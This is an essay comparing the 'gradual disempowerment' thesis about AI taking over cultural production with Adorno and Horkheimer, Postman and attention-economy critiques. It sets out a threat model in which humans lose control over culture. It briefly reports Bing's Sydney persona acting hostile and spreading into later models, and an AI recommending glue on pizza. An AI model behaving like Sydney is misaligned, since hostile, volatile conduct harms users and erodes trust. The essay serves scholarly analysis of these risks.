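# AI cultural disempowerment and its precursors: the culture industry thesis, Postman and the attention economy

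## The claim that AI could turn culture away from human interests

Some AI researchers fear AI cultural disempowerment, a process in which people lose influence over culture, and culture stops serving human interests, as artificial intelligence takes over making, choosing and passing on ideas and works. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the argument in January 2025. Critics of commercial culture made similar complaints about film and radio in the 1940s, television in the 1980s and social media from the 2000s onward. Writers on AI disagree about how much the AI argument adds to these complaints.

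*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) treats culture as one of three large systems that shape people's lives, along with the economy and the state. In its scenario, individuals, firms and governments each hand a little more work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and human influence declines as a result. This could happen without the sudden event that most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve, such as machines seizing control or people misusing them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible and could even lead to human extinction.

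### Alignment, explicit and implicit

In AI research, "alignment" usually describes how well an AI system does what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole societies, calling a system aligned to the degree that it "satisfies what humans want (individually or collectively)". They argue that certain mechanisms now keep the economy, culture and states partly in line with what people want, and that AI threatens those mechanisms. They do not claim that these systems are just or that they satisfy everyone.

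The economy is the clearest example. People steer it on purpose when they boycott a company, go on strike or donate to a cause, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit alignment. People also steer it without meaning to, because firms need workers and customers. This is implicit alignment, which is easy to overlook "because we have never seen its absence". Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century.

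The January 2025 abstract refers to societal systems being aligned with human "interests". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) changed the word to "preferences" in *Position*, their conference version of the paper. The difference matters for culture because people can want things that are bad for them and culture helps to form what they want.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the argument's assumption that society is aligned well enough today for its corrective feedback to work. If that assumption is wrong, everything that depends on it needs to be reconsidered. Someone who thinks commercial culture failed the public long ago will see less for AI to destroy.

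### How culture has stayed tied to people

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, practices, values and all forms of art and media. This breadth suits a theory of society but makes evidence harder to use, because a finding about pop songs may not apply to moral values.

They then treat culture as an evolving population of cultural variants, meaning ideas, practices, styles or works that people can copy, alter and pass on. Variation is the existence of different variants, transmission is their passage from one individual to another by teaching or observation, and selection is the process by which some become more common than others. A large change in any of the three can redirect a culture. Their European examples are gunpowder technology from China (variation), Gutenberg's press (transmission) and the Renaissance taste for classical ideals (selection). *Machine Culture*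 (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, had described AI's effects in the same terms.

Kulveit gives a more everyday example in a 2026 essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*: Black Forest cake, which exists in many versions. Some taste better, some use local ingredients, and some may now spread because they photograph well. No version has a recipe millions of words long, because nobody could pass it on. Human memory and attention have shaped the cake without anyone planning it.

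Culture therefore has both kinds of alignment. The explicit kind is deliberate steering, as when schools choose what to teach, critics argue over films, moderators remove posts, and campaigners promote their values. The implicit kind comes from culture's dependence on human participation. Until now a cultural variant has needed a host to store it and pass it on, and the host has almost always been a person. Recipes, crafts, currencies and ways of settling disputes often spread because they helped the communities that used them, while ideas that ruined their hosts tended to disappear with them.

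Kulveit and colleagues compare this process, which is not directed at human welfare, to natural selection. Natural selection favors reproduction, yet it has given animals pain that helps them avoid injury and pleasure that keeps them fed. On this view, culture has served people to a similar extent and for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues concede that harmful ideologies and institutions have often lasted, and they do not measure how closely culture has been tied to human welfare.

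Selection between groups might still protect culture after AI arrives. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) describes a simulation of many interacting individuals in which this selection favored uses of AI that help a culture build on its past achievements. The simulation shows that this effect is possible, but real groups may not compete in the right way, or soon enough, to produce it.

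### Recommender systems and language models

Most of the argument concerns two kinds of software. A recommender system picks and orders the items a person sees in a feed, a shop or a streaming service. Brinkmann and colleagues explain that content filtering matches items to a person's history, so a customer who bought running shoes sees running gear of similar price and design. Collaborative filtering looks for people with overlapping tastes. If two users like the same films and music, the system may offer one of them a book the other enjoyed.

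Companies often tune these systems to maximize engagement, meaning measured behavior such as clicks, watch time and replies. Platforms use engagement as a stand-in for what people value, and their profits depend on it. A recommender curates existing works by choosing and ranking them, but doesn't create new ones.

Developers build a language model by training a program on an enormous body of human writing to estimate how likely each word is to follow the words before it. After "once upon a", the estimate for "time" is very high. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, stress how much this process depends on human work. People wrote the training text, and tens of thousands of workers rate the models' answers so that further training can favor the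 better ones. Related models produce images, sound and video, and the term for making new works with any of these models is generation.

### Why AI would be the first technology of its kind

Kulveit and colleagues write that the printing press changed how culture spreads, the video camera changed how people create it, and web analytics, software that counts visits and clicks, changed how they track it. These technologies had enormous effects, but people remained indispensable because they still had to write books, read them and pass on the ideas. They argue that AI is the first technology that could "gradually replace human cognition in all roles" in cultural evolution. A model can write a song, another program can choose who hears it, and a chatbot can discuss it. AI systems may in time make up part of the audience too.

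*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that develops the argument, adds recommendation algorithms to that list of earlier tools, arguing that they "amplified and shaped human cultural participation without replacing it". That seems too simple, because a recommender already does much of the choosing that editors, shopkeepers and friends used to do. AI that generates culture is a sharper break with the past than AI that selects it.

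Brinkmann and colleagues had collected early cases of machines in each role, the best of which concerns the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. It played one move that it estimated a human would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but it rose abruptly after the match. Players adopted some of AlphaGo's strategies and also began to find moves unlike the program's or their own earlier ones.

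In Go, then, a machine supplied new variation, and people built on it. Brinkmann and colleagues expect a hybrid culture, in which people and machines may complement each other or specialize. They point out that cars did not end running as a sport, and that people may value a sympathetic message less once they know a machine wrote it. Kulveit and colleagues start from much the same facts but worry that machines could replace people. The Go case cannot show which view is right, because human players kept their tournaments, audience and reasons to play.

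Several pressures could still push people out of the other roles, even if no AI seeks power. AI companions offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from one another. AI-made stories and pictures are cheap and easy to personalize, which has won them users even where the best human work is better. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who abstain miss out on more. Societies also need time to learn the risks of a new medium, as they did with spam and social media addiction.

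### A change in what spreads and a change in how fast

Kulveit and colleagues describe two mechanisms by which an AI-run culture might drift away from human interests. One is a change in selection. Once AI systems create, choose and pass on works, variants may spread because they are easy for AIs to process or transmit, or because they benefit AI systems. What people like would then have less influence on what survives.

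Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and at times hostile. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, among them Llama 3.1 405B, would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues call the harm small but see the episode as an early sign of a cultural variant that machines help to sustain.

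Kulveit's essay gives another example. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested using glue to stop cheese sliding off pizza, an idea from an old Reddit joke. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. In both cases, people did much of the spreading because they found the material funny or alarming. The episodes show that models can store and reproduce odd patterns. They are weaker evidence that the patterns spread because machines reproduce them easily, rather than because people found them amusing.

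The other mechanism is speed. If far more computing power goes into producing and testing cultural variants, ones that exploit human weaknesses could emerge faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues hold that this danger would exist "even if selection pressures remained human-centric".

Faster pursuit of human attention is recognizably the older critics' subject, but they did not discuss works that spread because they are easy for a machine to reproduce, so each should be compared with their work separately.

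### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal within culture as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have allowed more elaborate traditional art, wider sharing of cultural knowledge and closer ties between tribes, yet these cultures remain marginal within modern states. Similarly, AI might produce most entertainment and teaching material, though still for human use. Human creators would work in niches or direct AI systems, and some would cater mainly to AI consumers, much as creators now cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues say this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to correct a harmful turn. The comparison illustrates the outcome better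 than the process leading to it, since conquest and dispossession did much to marginalize Indigenous cultures.

Absolute disempowerment means that people no longer matter to the production of culture or benefit from it. Culture might change too fast for people to understand. Ideologies carried by AI systems might lead to people being used as a resource in conflicts they barely understand, or machine-made content might hold their attention far more strongly than today's social media does. In the extreme case, culture would consist mainly of exchanges between AI systems. This outcome has no historical parallel, and the case for it rests entirely on extrapolating from the proposed mechanisms.

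Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that AI would turn culture that far from human interests. He argues that if people keep their wealth, they will dominate demand for culture even when AI dominates supply. He also expects that people AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. But he grants that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that this constraint would lapse once AI makes human labor obsolete. A commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* replies that money is poor protection, because culture helps set the goals people spend it on. Both accept that the constraint may disappear, but they disagree about whether consumer demand could replace it.

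### Three older critiques, and the charge of renaming

The oldest relevant tradition comes from the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer (1944), who wrote in *The Culture Industry* that culture "now impresses the same stamp on everything" and described film, radio and magazines as one uniform system. They used "culture industry" to mean culture that large firms produce as a standardized commodity, and chose the term over "mass culture" to deny that this culture arose from the masses themselves.

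In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American critic Neil Postman argued that television's form turned politics, news, religion and education into entertainment. He thought better programs would not have fixed this, because the problem was how the medium trained people to think.

Writers on the attention economy describe a market in which firms compete to capture and sell scarce human attention. The economist Herbert Simon supplied the premise in 1971, observing that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Later critics applied it to social media companies, whose advertising income depends on keeping people on the platform.

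The AI claim can look like an old complaint about a new technology when set beside these precursors. Farrell and colleagues come close to saying so. They class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as technologies that let people use information others have gathered, and they hold that debates about the models "continue deep-rooted historical worries and hopes". Print and television also raised fears of misinformation and sameness. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi made the case again in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call AI another stage in a long Industrial Revolution. A reader of Kulveit's essay objected more bluntly that its concrete mechanisms were either unconvincing "or already well-known".

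The worry can be serious even though it resembles earlier ones. Farrell and colleagues consider many of the earlier fears justified, and they ask scholars to study both what the new arguments share with the old and what is particular to the new technology. One of them, James Evans, later co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), which puts more emphasis on what is new. The three still call AI a cultural and social technology, but they also expect it to bring evolutionary dynamics "unprecedented in human cultural history".

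The charge of renaming is therefore best tested on each part of the AI claim separately. There are three possible verdicts.

- A part is relabelled if it has the same mechanism and the same prediction as an older critique. An example is the complaint that a few large firms sell everyone similar works, with an AI company in the place of a film studio.
- A part is amplified if the mechanism is the same but stronger or faster. Platforms already test which posts hold people longest. A model that writes thousands of candidate posts for the same test speeds up a process that critics of the attention economy have described.
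- A part is new if it has a different mechanism and an observable consequence that the older critique does not predict. Sydney is a candidate. If patterns spread because models reproduce them easily, some should persist even when audiences do not prefer them and no firm profits from them. AI companies have in fact modified their public models to keep Sydney-like behavior out.

A verdict concerns originality and leaves truth open. A relabelled claim may be correct, and a new one may describe something that never happens.

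## How commercial production standardizes culture

We need to know what the older critics predicted to tell whether any part of the AI claim repeats theirs under a new label. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote *The Culture Industry* in California, where they had settled after leaving Nazi Germany. They were answering sociologists who thought that the decline of religion and the growth of specialization had left modern culture in chaos. Adorno and Horkheimer thought it had too much order, which they traced from the firms that own culture to the people who consume it. Adorno had already analyzed one case, the hit song, in detail in *On Popular Music* (1941). He returned to the thesis, with some concessions, in *Culture Industry Reconsidered* (1963).

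### From ownership to formula

A few studios and radio networks dominated American entertainment in the 1940s. Adorno and Horkheimer considered these companies weak compared with the steel, oil, electricity and chemical industries. The most powerful broadcaster depended on the electrical industry and the film studios on banks, so neither could risk offending the rest of big business. Executives across the firms were also determined to approve nothing that broke their own rules, though Adorno and Horkheimer doubted that even the executives were really in control.

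Firms in this position avoid risk. Film producers distrusted any manuscript not backed by a bestseller and relied on formulas. A viewer could tell from the start how a film would end and who would be rewarded or punished. The incidents along the way, such as the hero's brief disgrace or his defiance of a spoiled heiress, were ready-made parts that a writer could insert anywhere.

The industry attributed the sameness of its products to technology, arguing that a medium that serves millions of people from a few centers has to send them all the same thing. Adorno and Horkheimer replied that the sameness came from the economic use of the technology, not from the technology itself. They pointed to Germany before Hitler, where public money had sheltered theaters, orchestras, museums and universities from the market and so left artists some independence.

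Adorno's account of songwriting is more precise about concentrated ownership, which he thought preserved musical formulas that competition had created. Economies of scale explain why cars and breakfast cereals are alike, but they can't explain why songs are, because composers still worked by hand and an unusual song cost no more to write than a conventional one. Adorno thought that when one song succeeded, hundreds of others copied it, and the best-selling features became the standard. Then a few large agencies gained control of promotion and refused songs that broke the standard, which "froze" it.

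### One hit song, part by part

In Adorno's account, a standard hit has a 32-bar chorus and a melody that spans an octave and one note. It belongs to a known type, such as the mother song, the nonsense song or the lament for a lost girl. Adorno wrote that "complications have no consequences" in these songs, because each section begins and ends on the most basic chords, whatever happens in between, so the listener always returns to something familiar.

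Adorno contrasted hit songs with the introduction to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony, where the second theme gets its character from its contrast with the first and would mean little alone. In a hit, the opening of the chorus could be swapped with the opening of countless others and listeners could still follow the song. He objected to this interchangeability rather than to simplicity. He granted that jazz arrangements had more complex rhythms than the early Viennese classics, and that the tune of "Deep Purple" was harder to follow than most of Haydn's.

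Because popular songs were so similar, the industry made them stand out by "plugging", which meant repeating a song until it caught on. A song fit for plugging needed one distinguishing feature, such as an odd chord or an unusual sound, but had to be conventional in every other way. Adorno believed that any song that met these conditions could become a hit if publishers, bands, radio and film supported it.

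Adorno used Cole Porter's "Night and Day" to show how repetition leads people to like a song. The listener first has a vague sense of having heard the tune, then suddenly recognizes it as "Night and Day", the song everyone knows. Naming it brings a small thrill of ownership, since a person who can recall a tune at will has it for good. Finally, the listener credits that pleasure to the music and decides that "Night and Day" is a good song. Adorno warned that these elements blend in real experience and need not occur in order.

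The example fits his own rules badly because Porter's chorus is 48 bars long. Adorno and Horkheimer later allowed for such cases, writing that an unusual length or range was more acceptable in a hit than a hidden detail of melody or harmony that broke the idiom. That may be true, but testing a song against this standard takes a trained ear rather than a count of its bars.

The later reputation of these songs is also awkward for Adorno. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede et al., 2026) points out that in 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's songwriting business, as kitsch, and that people now call them the Great American Songbook. Adorno accepted some revivals, saying that old hits from the competitive years still had life in them. But he used "Night and Day", which singers still perform, to explain how listeners mistake familiarity for quality.

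### Something for every kind of customer

A single formula would not appeal to everyone, so market researchers divided the public by income and colored the groups red, green and blue on their charts. Studios made expensive A films and cheap B films, and publishers sold magazines at several prices. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that "something is provided for all so that none may escape." They compared the result to Chrysler and General Motors cars, whose differences they thought any child interested in cars could tell were illusory.

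Adorno called this kind of difference pseudo-individualization. It gives mass-produced culture "the halo of free choice", and it depends on standardization, because variations are safe to sell only when they follow a pattern the customer already knows. He said popular music had become a multiple-choice questionnaire. Fans argued over whether Benny Goodman's swing was better than Guy Lombardo's sweeter style, and by choosing a side they accepted the choice on offer.

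Adorno's main musical example is the jazz break, a short passage in which a soloist seems to play freely but has to stay within the song's chords and meter and lead back to the expected place. He reasoned that these limits left few possibilities, which players had soon used up, and that improvisation had become a stock of clichés.

A standardized frame can leave more room for originality than Adorno supposed. In the 1940s, the musicians who created bebop often improvised over the chords of existing popular songs, as Charlie Parker did when he built "Ko-Ko" on "Cherokee", and many dance-band fans found the results unrecognizable. To demonstrate pseudo-individualization, a critic therefore has to show that the variations are shallow as well as that the works share a frame.

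### How audiences come to want the product

Adorno asked where people's desire for commercial entertainment came from. He partly accepted entertainment companies' usual reply to critics, that they give people what they want, because no firm could shape people who had no desire for its products.

Adorno argued that factory and office jobs leave people bored and tired, so in the evening they want stimulation that takes no effort. Formulaic entertainment suits them because it seems lively but follows familiar patterns. After years of it, they have learned what a song or a film ought to be like, and anything else strikes them as unnatural. They buy more of the familiar kind, and firms take the sales as proof of demand and make the next product to match. In *Minima Moralia*, Adorno wrote that the industry "counterfeits" its customers' reactions more than it adapts to them.

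Herbert Marcuse, a colleague of theirs, gave this idea its best-known form in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He called a need false if powerful interests impose it on people and it helps keep them in toil and subjection, even when satisfying it feels good. He thought people must ultimately judge for themselves which of their needs are true, but can do so only once they are free.

Part of the thesis concerns perception. Immanuel Kant had argued that the mind actively shapes experience by fitting what the senses deliver to general concepts. To see a dog, a person has to recognize a moving shape as an instance of the concept "dog", and Kant called the procedure that makes this possible schematism. Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that industry's main service to the customer is "to do his schematising for him". A film's music, lighting and casting already identify the hero and the villain, and the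 plot moves too fast for viewers to interpret anything for themselves. The comparison with Kant works better as an analogy than as a theory of the mind, because he was describing a condition of all experience, while a film does some of a viewer's interpreting for two hours.

Adorno and Horkheimer were also concerned with whether audiences could reply. They contrasted the telephone, which let each subscriber speak as well as listen, with radio, which turned everyone into a listener to identical programs and offered no "machinery of rejoinder". Amateur broadcasters existed, but they had to accept control from above, and talent scouts and studio competitions selected the performers who fitted in. The difference between telephone and radio comes more from law and business than from physics, since a radio can transmit as well as receive.

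### What the thesis predicts

Adorno and Horkheimer didn't set out their thesis as a list of hypotheses, but it does imply claims that researchers can check.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Works differ on the surface and match in structure, especially where a few firms control production | Structural variety that holds steady or grows as ownership becomes more concentrated |
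| Heavy promotion can make a hit of any song that meets the minimum requirements | Heavily promoted songs that fail about as often as others |
| Culture that public money shelters from the market stays more varied | Subsidized theaters and broadcasters that are just as formulaic as commercial ones |
| Unconventional artists succeed only as exceptions that leave the rules in place | Outsiders who change what the large firms make |
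| People would hardly miss most radio stations and cinemas if they closed | People who go without for some weeks and will pay to get them back |

The culture industry thesis treats audiences as less passive than its reputation suggests. Adorno and Horkheimer describe moviegoers who react automatically, but Adorno ended his essay on popular music by rejecting the idea that listeners had become insects with conditioned reflexes. He was writing about jitterbugs, the most devoted swing dancers, who he thought had to work themselves into a frenzy because they half knew that something was phony. In 1963 he still held that people want a deception they can see through.

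He even proposed filming jitterbug dancers while recording the music, to check whether they moved to the syncopations they claimed to love or only to the underlying beat. If they followed only the beat, he would take that as a sign that their excitement was put on. The experiment would test his claim, but it favors his conclusion because someone can enjoy a syncopation without dancing to it. Researchers who later studied audiences directly found them choosier and more inventive than even this version of the thesis allows.

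### Can anything count against it?

Critics have long charged that the thesis is unfalsifiable, and some passages give them reason to. Adorno and Horkheimer call the public's approval "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". Adorno also fits disapproval into the thesis by explaining ridicule of last year's fashions as revenge for tastes that the industry forced on people. Adorno and Horkheimer write that Orson Welles's departures from Hollywood's conventions confirmed those conventions, and they count a studio's losses on a fading star as a legitimate expense of the system.

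The claim about approval is nevertheless easier to test than it looks, because it implies that supply shapes taste. An experimenter could give similar groups of people different music for some months and then see what each group chose. If their choices followed what they had been hearing, sales would be poor evidence of what people want independently of the industry. If their choices didn't change, that would weaken the argument that the industry shapes the needs it serves.

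Adorno's position on evidence was mixed. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* recounts that, while working on a radio research project in the United States after emigrating, he disagreed with colleagues about listeners' "spontaneous" reactions, which he regarded as preconditioned. This is a fair objection to surveys of likes and dislikes, which don't show where a taste came from, but a much weaker one to experiments that vary what people hear. In 1963 he conceded that research had produced no airtight case for the harmful effects of particular products, and said an imaginative experiment could do better. He then wrote that one could assume the effects anyway, since steady drops hollow the stone.

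The distinction between true and false needs is harder to justify. Reeves and Sinnicks (2023), in *Totally Administered Heteronomy*, defend Adorno but grant that nobody can tell true needs from false ones by observation. On their reading, a critic infers from visible suffering which needs society has frustrated, and the theory is credible because it explains a great deal at once.

Adorno's theory may explain a great deal, but that counts for little unless it does better than a rival. One obvious rival says that tired people choose easy entertainment because they enjoy it. Both theories predict that tired people will watch easy entertainment, but they differ about what would happen if work became lighter. Adorno thought that only people whose lives put less strain on them could give art their full attention, so he should expect more people to take up demanding art. The rival gives no reason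 to expect much change.

Some recent work on the culture industry thesis doesn't try to test it. Carrasco-Campos (2025), in *Capitalismo de plataformas y cultura administrada*, treats the culture industry as a critical category rather than something to measure, and argues that the freer people's choices appear, the more deeply platforms have already shaped their desires. On that view, more choice is a sign of tighter control, so no amount of variety could count against the thesis.

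### Benjamin's hopes and Miège's many industries

The critic Walter Benjamin, a friend of Adorno's, was more hopeful about the same technologies. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, Benjamin (1935) argued that copying destroys a work's "aura", the authority it has as a unique object with its own place and history. Photographs and films have no original in that sense. He welcomed much of this change because aura had tied art to ritual and kept ordinary people at a reverent distance. He thought that cinema audiences judged films with the ease of experts, and that people who recoiled from Picasso enjoyed Chaplin's films. He also noted that newspapers were printing more letters and reports from readers, so any reader might become a writer.

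Benjamin thought that film audiences could develop a habit of judging what they saw, even in a commercial cinema. He knew that money could spoil this, and wrote that the film business had built up the cult of the star to replace the aura it had destroyed. Adorno made nearly the same observation in 1963, when he said that the culture industry keeps the decaying aura alive "as a foggy mist". But he disagreed with Benjamin about what audiences can do while large firms own the equipment, because he thought the firms had already done the judging for them in making the product.

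The French communication scholar Bernard Miège objected to the singular term "culture industry". From the 1970s he and his colleagues studied how particular businesses make money from culture, and found several cultural industries that work differently. Magis (2024) notes that this tradition did much to establish media studies in France but never settled on English terms for its main concepts. *Networks, Society, and Polis* sets out the tradition's two basic models. In the editorial model, consumers pay for each work, such as a book or a digital track. In the flow model, somebody else, usually an advertiser, pays for a continuous service such as broadcasting. Many businesses mix the two.

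The publishing and broadcasting models lead to different expectations about variety. A publisher can't tell which books will sell, so it has a reason to issue many different ones and let a few successes pay for the failures. A broadcaster that depends on advertising has to hold an audience hour after hour, which favors familiar, regular programming. Adorno and Horkheimer's description therefore fits radio much better than books. Miège also thought that artists and audiences had resisted commerce with some success, and that industrial production had sometimes encouraged innovation.

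Adorno admitted in 1963 that the industry's bad investments were "considerable", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms manufacture demand at will. He could still answer that a studio may be unsure which Western will sell but quite sure that it should make Westerns. Miège's approach also allows that industry keeps spreading into culture. *There are still many Dissimilarities between Creative Industries and Cultural Industries*, a paper in the same tradition, describes a "continuous extension" of industrial methods to new symbolic goods. For AI, it matters who pays, because a chatbot funded by subscriptions and a video feed funded by advertising give their owners different reasons to make works alike.

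### From studios to feeds and generative models

Reeves and Sinnicks think recent technology has made Adorno more persuasive, and describe an "algorithmic culture industry". Their best example is the streaming service that starts the next episode as the credits roll, which removes the moment when a viewer might have decided to stop. They also cite the menu category "Binge-Worthy Series". They argue that using the like button trains people to judge what they read, and eventually what they think, by whether it pleases them. These details show what the designers intended, but they are weaker evidence of the effect on viewers, many of whom still stop watching.

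Carrasco-Campos applies the same reasoning to recommendations. Platforms now sort people by behavior instead of income, and can do so one person at a time. He argues that personalization continues standardization because people receive different selections of works that remain much alike. Reeves and Sinnicks repeat Adorno's own warning that blaming the technology itself hides the commercial pressures that shaped it.

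A passage Adorno wrote in 1941 fits generative models well. He observed that human craft helped conceal how standardized songs were. If that craft ever disappeared, the industry would need "a synthetic means of hiding standardization", and he thought the elements of it already existed. Suppose a thousand parents ask the same model for a bedtime story about their own child, and each story has the right name, town and pet. If the plots are the same apart from those details, the stories are pseudo-individualized in Adorno's sense. The model would take this further than the 1940s studios did, by varying the product for each child instead of each income group.

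Personalized output fits poorly with the economic part of the thesis, which holds that a mass producer standardizes in order to reach a large market. Kommers and colleagues argue that some works have always gone unmade because too few people wanted them to justify the cost. When a work costs almost nothing to make, an audience of one is enough. Their examples include a conversation with a simulated Power Ranger and a realistic picture of oneself walking on the moon. They also think that most AI slop flattens individual variation into stock patterns, so cheap production may widen the range of subjects while narrowing the style.

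Adorno's account of why people like popular songs also doesn't easily apply to a story that one family reads once. In his account, a listener who recognizes "Night and Day" joins the crowd that made it famous, and a plugged song depends on that crowd. The family's story has no such crowd, so if people love such stories anyway, something other than plugging must explain it.

The contrast between telephone and radio does not fit chatbots either. Like telephone callers, a chatbot's users can answer it, reject what it has written and ask for something else, which radio listeners could not do. But the chatbot is a company's product, and that one company decides how it replies to every user.

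Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, argues that AI generation is a real break from mechanical reproduction and that critical theory needs new concepts for it. The photographs and films that Benjamin wrote about reproduced something people had made or done, whereas a model produces works that had no human original. Berry calls the result "the Inversion", a term he borrows from YouTube engineers. In 2013, when bots supplied about half the site's traffic, some engineers feared that its fraud detection would flip and treat human visitors as fake. Berry uses the term more broadly for a condition in which people assume that a work is machine-made until someone proves otherwise.

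He distinguishes this from pseudo-individualization, which gives people a false sense of choice within a culture that others made for them. Under the Inversion, he argues, people lose all connection to making culture, and their own consciousness becomes partly synthetic. His examples of this synthetic consciousness are compulsive TikTok use and fake news. Both were common before generative models, so they cannot show what those models add.

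Berry's stronger case comes from music streaming, where some operators use software to produce endless ambient tracks and networks of fake listeners to play them, earning a small payment for each play. He cites an estimate that up to 10 percent of all streams in 2021 were fake, though this includes fake plays of music made by people. Adorno and Horkheimer did not describe a product that needs no audience, and their circle of manipulated needs does not apply here because there are no listeners to manipulate. Still, the money comes from human subscribers and advertisers, and the operators can collect it only while the streaming company mistakes their bots for people.

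## Postman on how a medium shapes thought, and language models as a medium

Adorno and Horkheimer blamed companies rather than the technology for the sameness of film and radio. Neil Postman, who taught communication at New York University, thought the technology mattered more. He argued that the form of a medium favors some kinds of content and reasoning over others, no matter who owns the equipment.

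Postman's simplest example, in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), is the smoke signal. He did not know what Native Americans had said with smoke, but he was sure it was not philosophy. He argued that puffs of smoke are too simple for an argument about existence, and that a philosopher would run out of wood or blankets "long before he reached his second axiom".

Postman took the idea from two Canadian scholars. Marshall McLuhan coined the slogan "the medium is the message". In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, Postman (1998) took this to mean that every technology leads people to use their minds in a particular way. For example, people without writing prize memory and proverbs, while people who can write things down regard feats of memory as a waste of time. The economic historian Harold Innis argued that an important medium gives power to those who master it, and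 that a new medium breaks up their "knowledge monopoly" and creates another. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) wrote that print had favored schoolteachers and that television might slowly put them out of work.

### From print to television

Postman believed that print trained Americans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow an argument. A page sets out claims in order, and a reader can turn back to check whether the writer has contradicted himself. Readers also get used to waiting for a conclusion.

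The telegraph filled newspapers with reports from places their readers would never see. Postman asked how often the morning news leads anyone to change their plans for the day or helps them solve a problem. A weather forecast or a report of a nearby crime might, but most news only gives people something to talk about. Postman called the relation between information and action the "information-action ratio", and he thought the share of information people could act on had fallen since the telegraph.

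Postman objected that television presents every subject as entertainment, though he had no quarrel with entertaining programs themselves. On the news, exciting music plays, good-looking newscasters chat between items, and after several minutes of murder and disaster they invite the audience to join them tomorrow. Viewers accept, he argued, because everything about the program gives them the impression that the news isn't serious. He thought television had made it impossible for an overweight person to run for high office and had reduced political campaigns to 30-second commercials. He also said that *Sesame Street* taught children to love television rather than school. Newspapers, classrooms and churches then copied television's style.

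Postman therefore concluded that "we would all be better off if television got worse, not better." In his view, a silly program does not affect serious thought, but a good program about science or religion teaches viewers to expect those subjects to amuse them.

### Huxley's warning, and the question of owners

Postman used two novels to describe the danger. The state in George Orwell's *1984* hides the truth and controls people through pain, while the state in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* controls them through pleasure and doesn't need to ban books because nobody wants to read them. Postman thought Americans had watched for Orwell's kind of tyranny and missed Huxley's. He remarked that tyrants who censor at least assume the public can tell serious speech from entertainment and cares about the difference.

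If Huxley was right, a culture can give people exactly what they want and still harm them. A preference-based definition of alignment, such as the one in the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, would miss that harm.

Postman's diagnosis also implies a different remedy. Adorno and Horkheimer believed that public money could shelter culture from the market, but Postman expected much less from a change of owner, because he saw "no conspiracy here" and thought producers were making what suited television.

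He was not consistent about this. In his 1998 talk he blamed entrepreneurs who wanted to turn television into "a vast and unsleeping money machine", and he said that capitalists needed watching. His best evidence also suggests that money matters. The news anchor Robert MacNeil described the aim of television news as constant stimulation, with no idea held for more than a few seconds. Pictures may encourage that pace, but so does the need to keep an audience for advertisers. MacNeil's own program ran for an hour on American public television and relied on long interviews, so television could present an argument when someone paid for it.

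### Three weaknesses in the argument

Critics of this tradition accuse it of technological determinism, the belief that a technology determines its own social effects. Postman supported the charge when he wrote in *Technopoly* that a technology, once admitted, "plays out its hand", but he ended the 1998 talk by saying that a technology's capacity for good or evil depends entirely on people's awareness of what it does. A milder claim, that a medium makes some uses easy and others hard, is more believable but predicts less. The forecast about schoolteachers has not come true so far, since schools still employ millions of them.

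Postman also compared print at its best with television on an ordinary evening. But the age of print had serious failings too. In 1835 the *New York Sun* ran a series reporting that an astronomer had seen winged people on the moon, and in much of the American South it was a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Postman admitted that print had drawbacks, among them a "sordid if not lethal" patriotism, but he was harder on newer tools. He complained that computing had produced no "great computerers" to set beside the great writers and painters, to which Kaplan (1995) replied in *What Neil Postman has to say* that there are no great "pencilers" either.

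The most serious problem with Postman's argument is that his evidence cannot separate the effects of television from those of advertising, longer schooling or changes in party politics. He relied on history, quotation and examples, which make his account vivid, but to isolate television's effects he would have needed to compare similar people with and without it, or countries that fund it differently.

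### What a chatbot makes easy and hard

Scholars in media ecology, the field that grew out of McLuhan's and Postman's work, now study AI. *Special Issue introduction* (2024), which opened the first issue on AI in the journal *Explorations in Media Ecology*, concludes that generative AI tools are media. In *Reshaping Perception Through Technology*, Pourdavood and Jacob (2026) argue that AI is better understood as a new medium than as an artificial intelligence. They are more hopeful than Postman and expect AI to make new forms of creativity possible, as writing did. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) places language models in the history of writing, between a vast archive of human texts and the people who must interpret and check the models' output.

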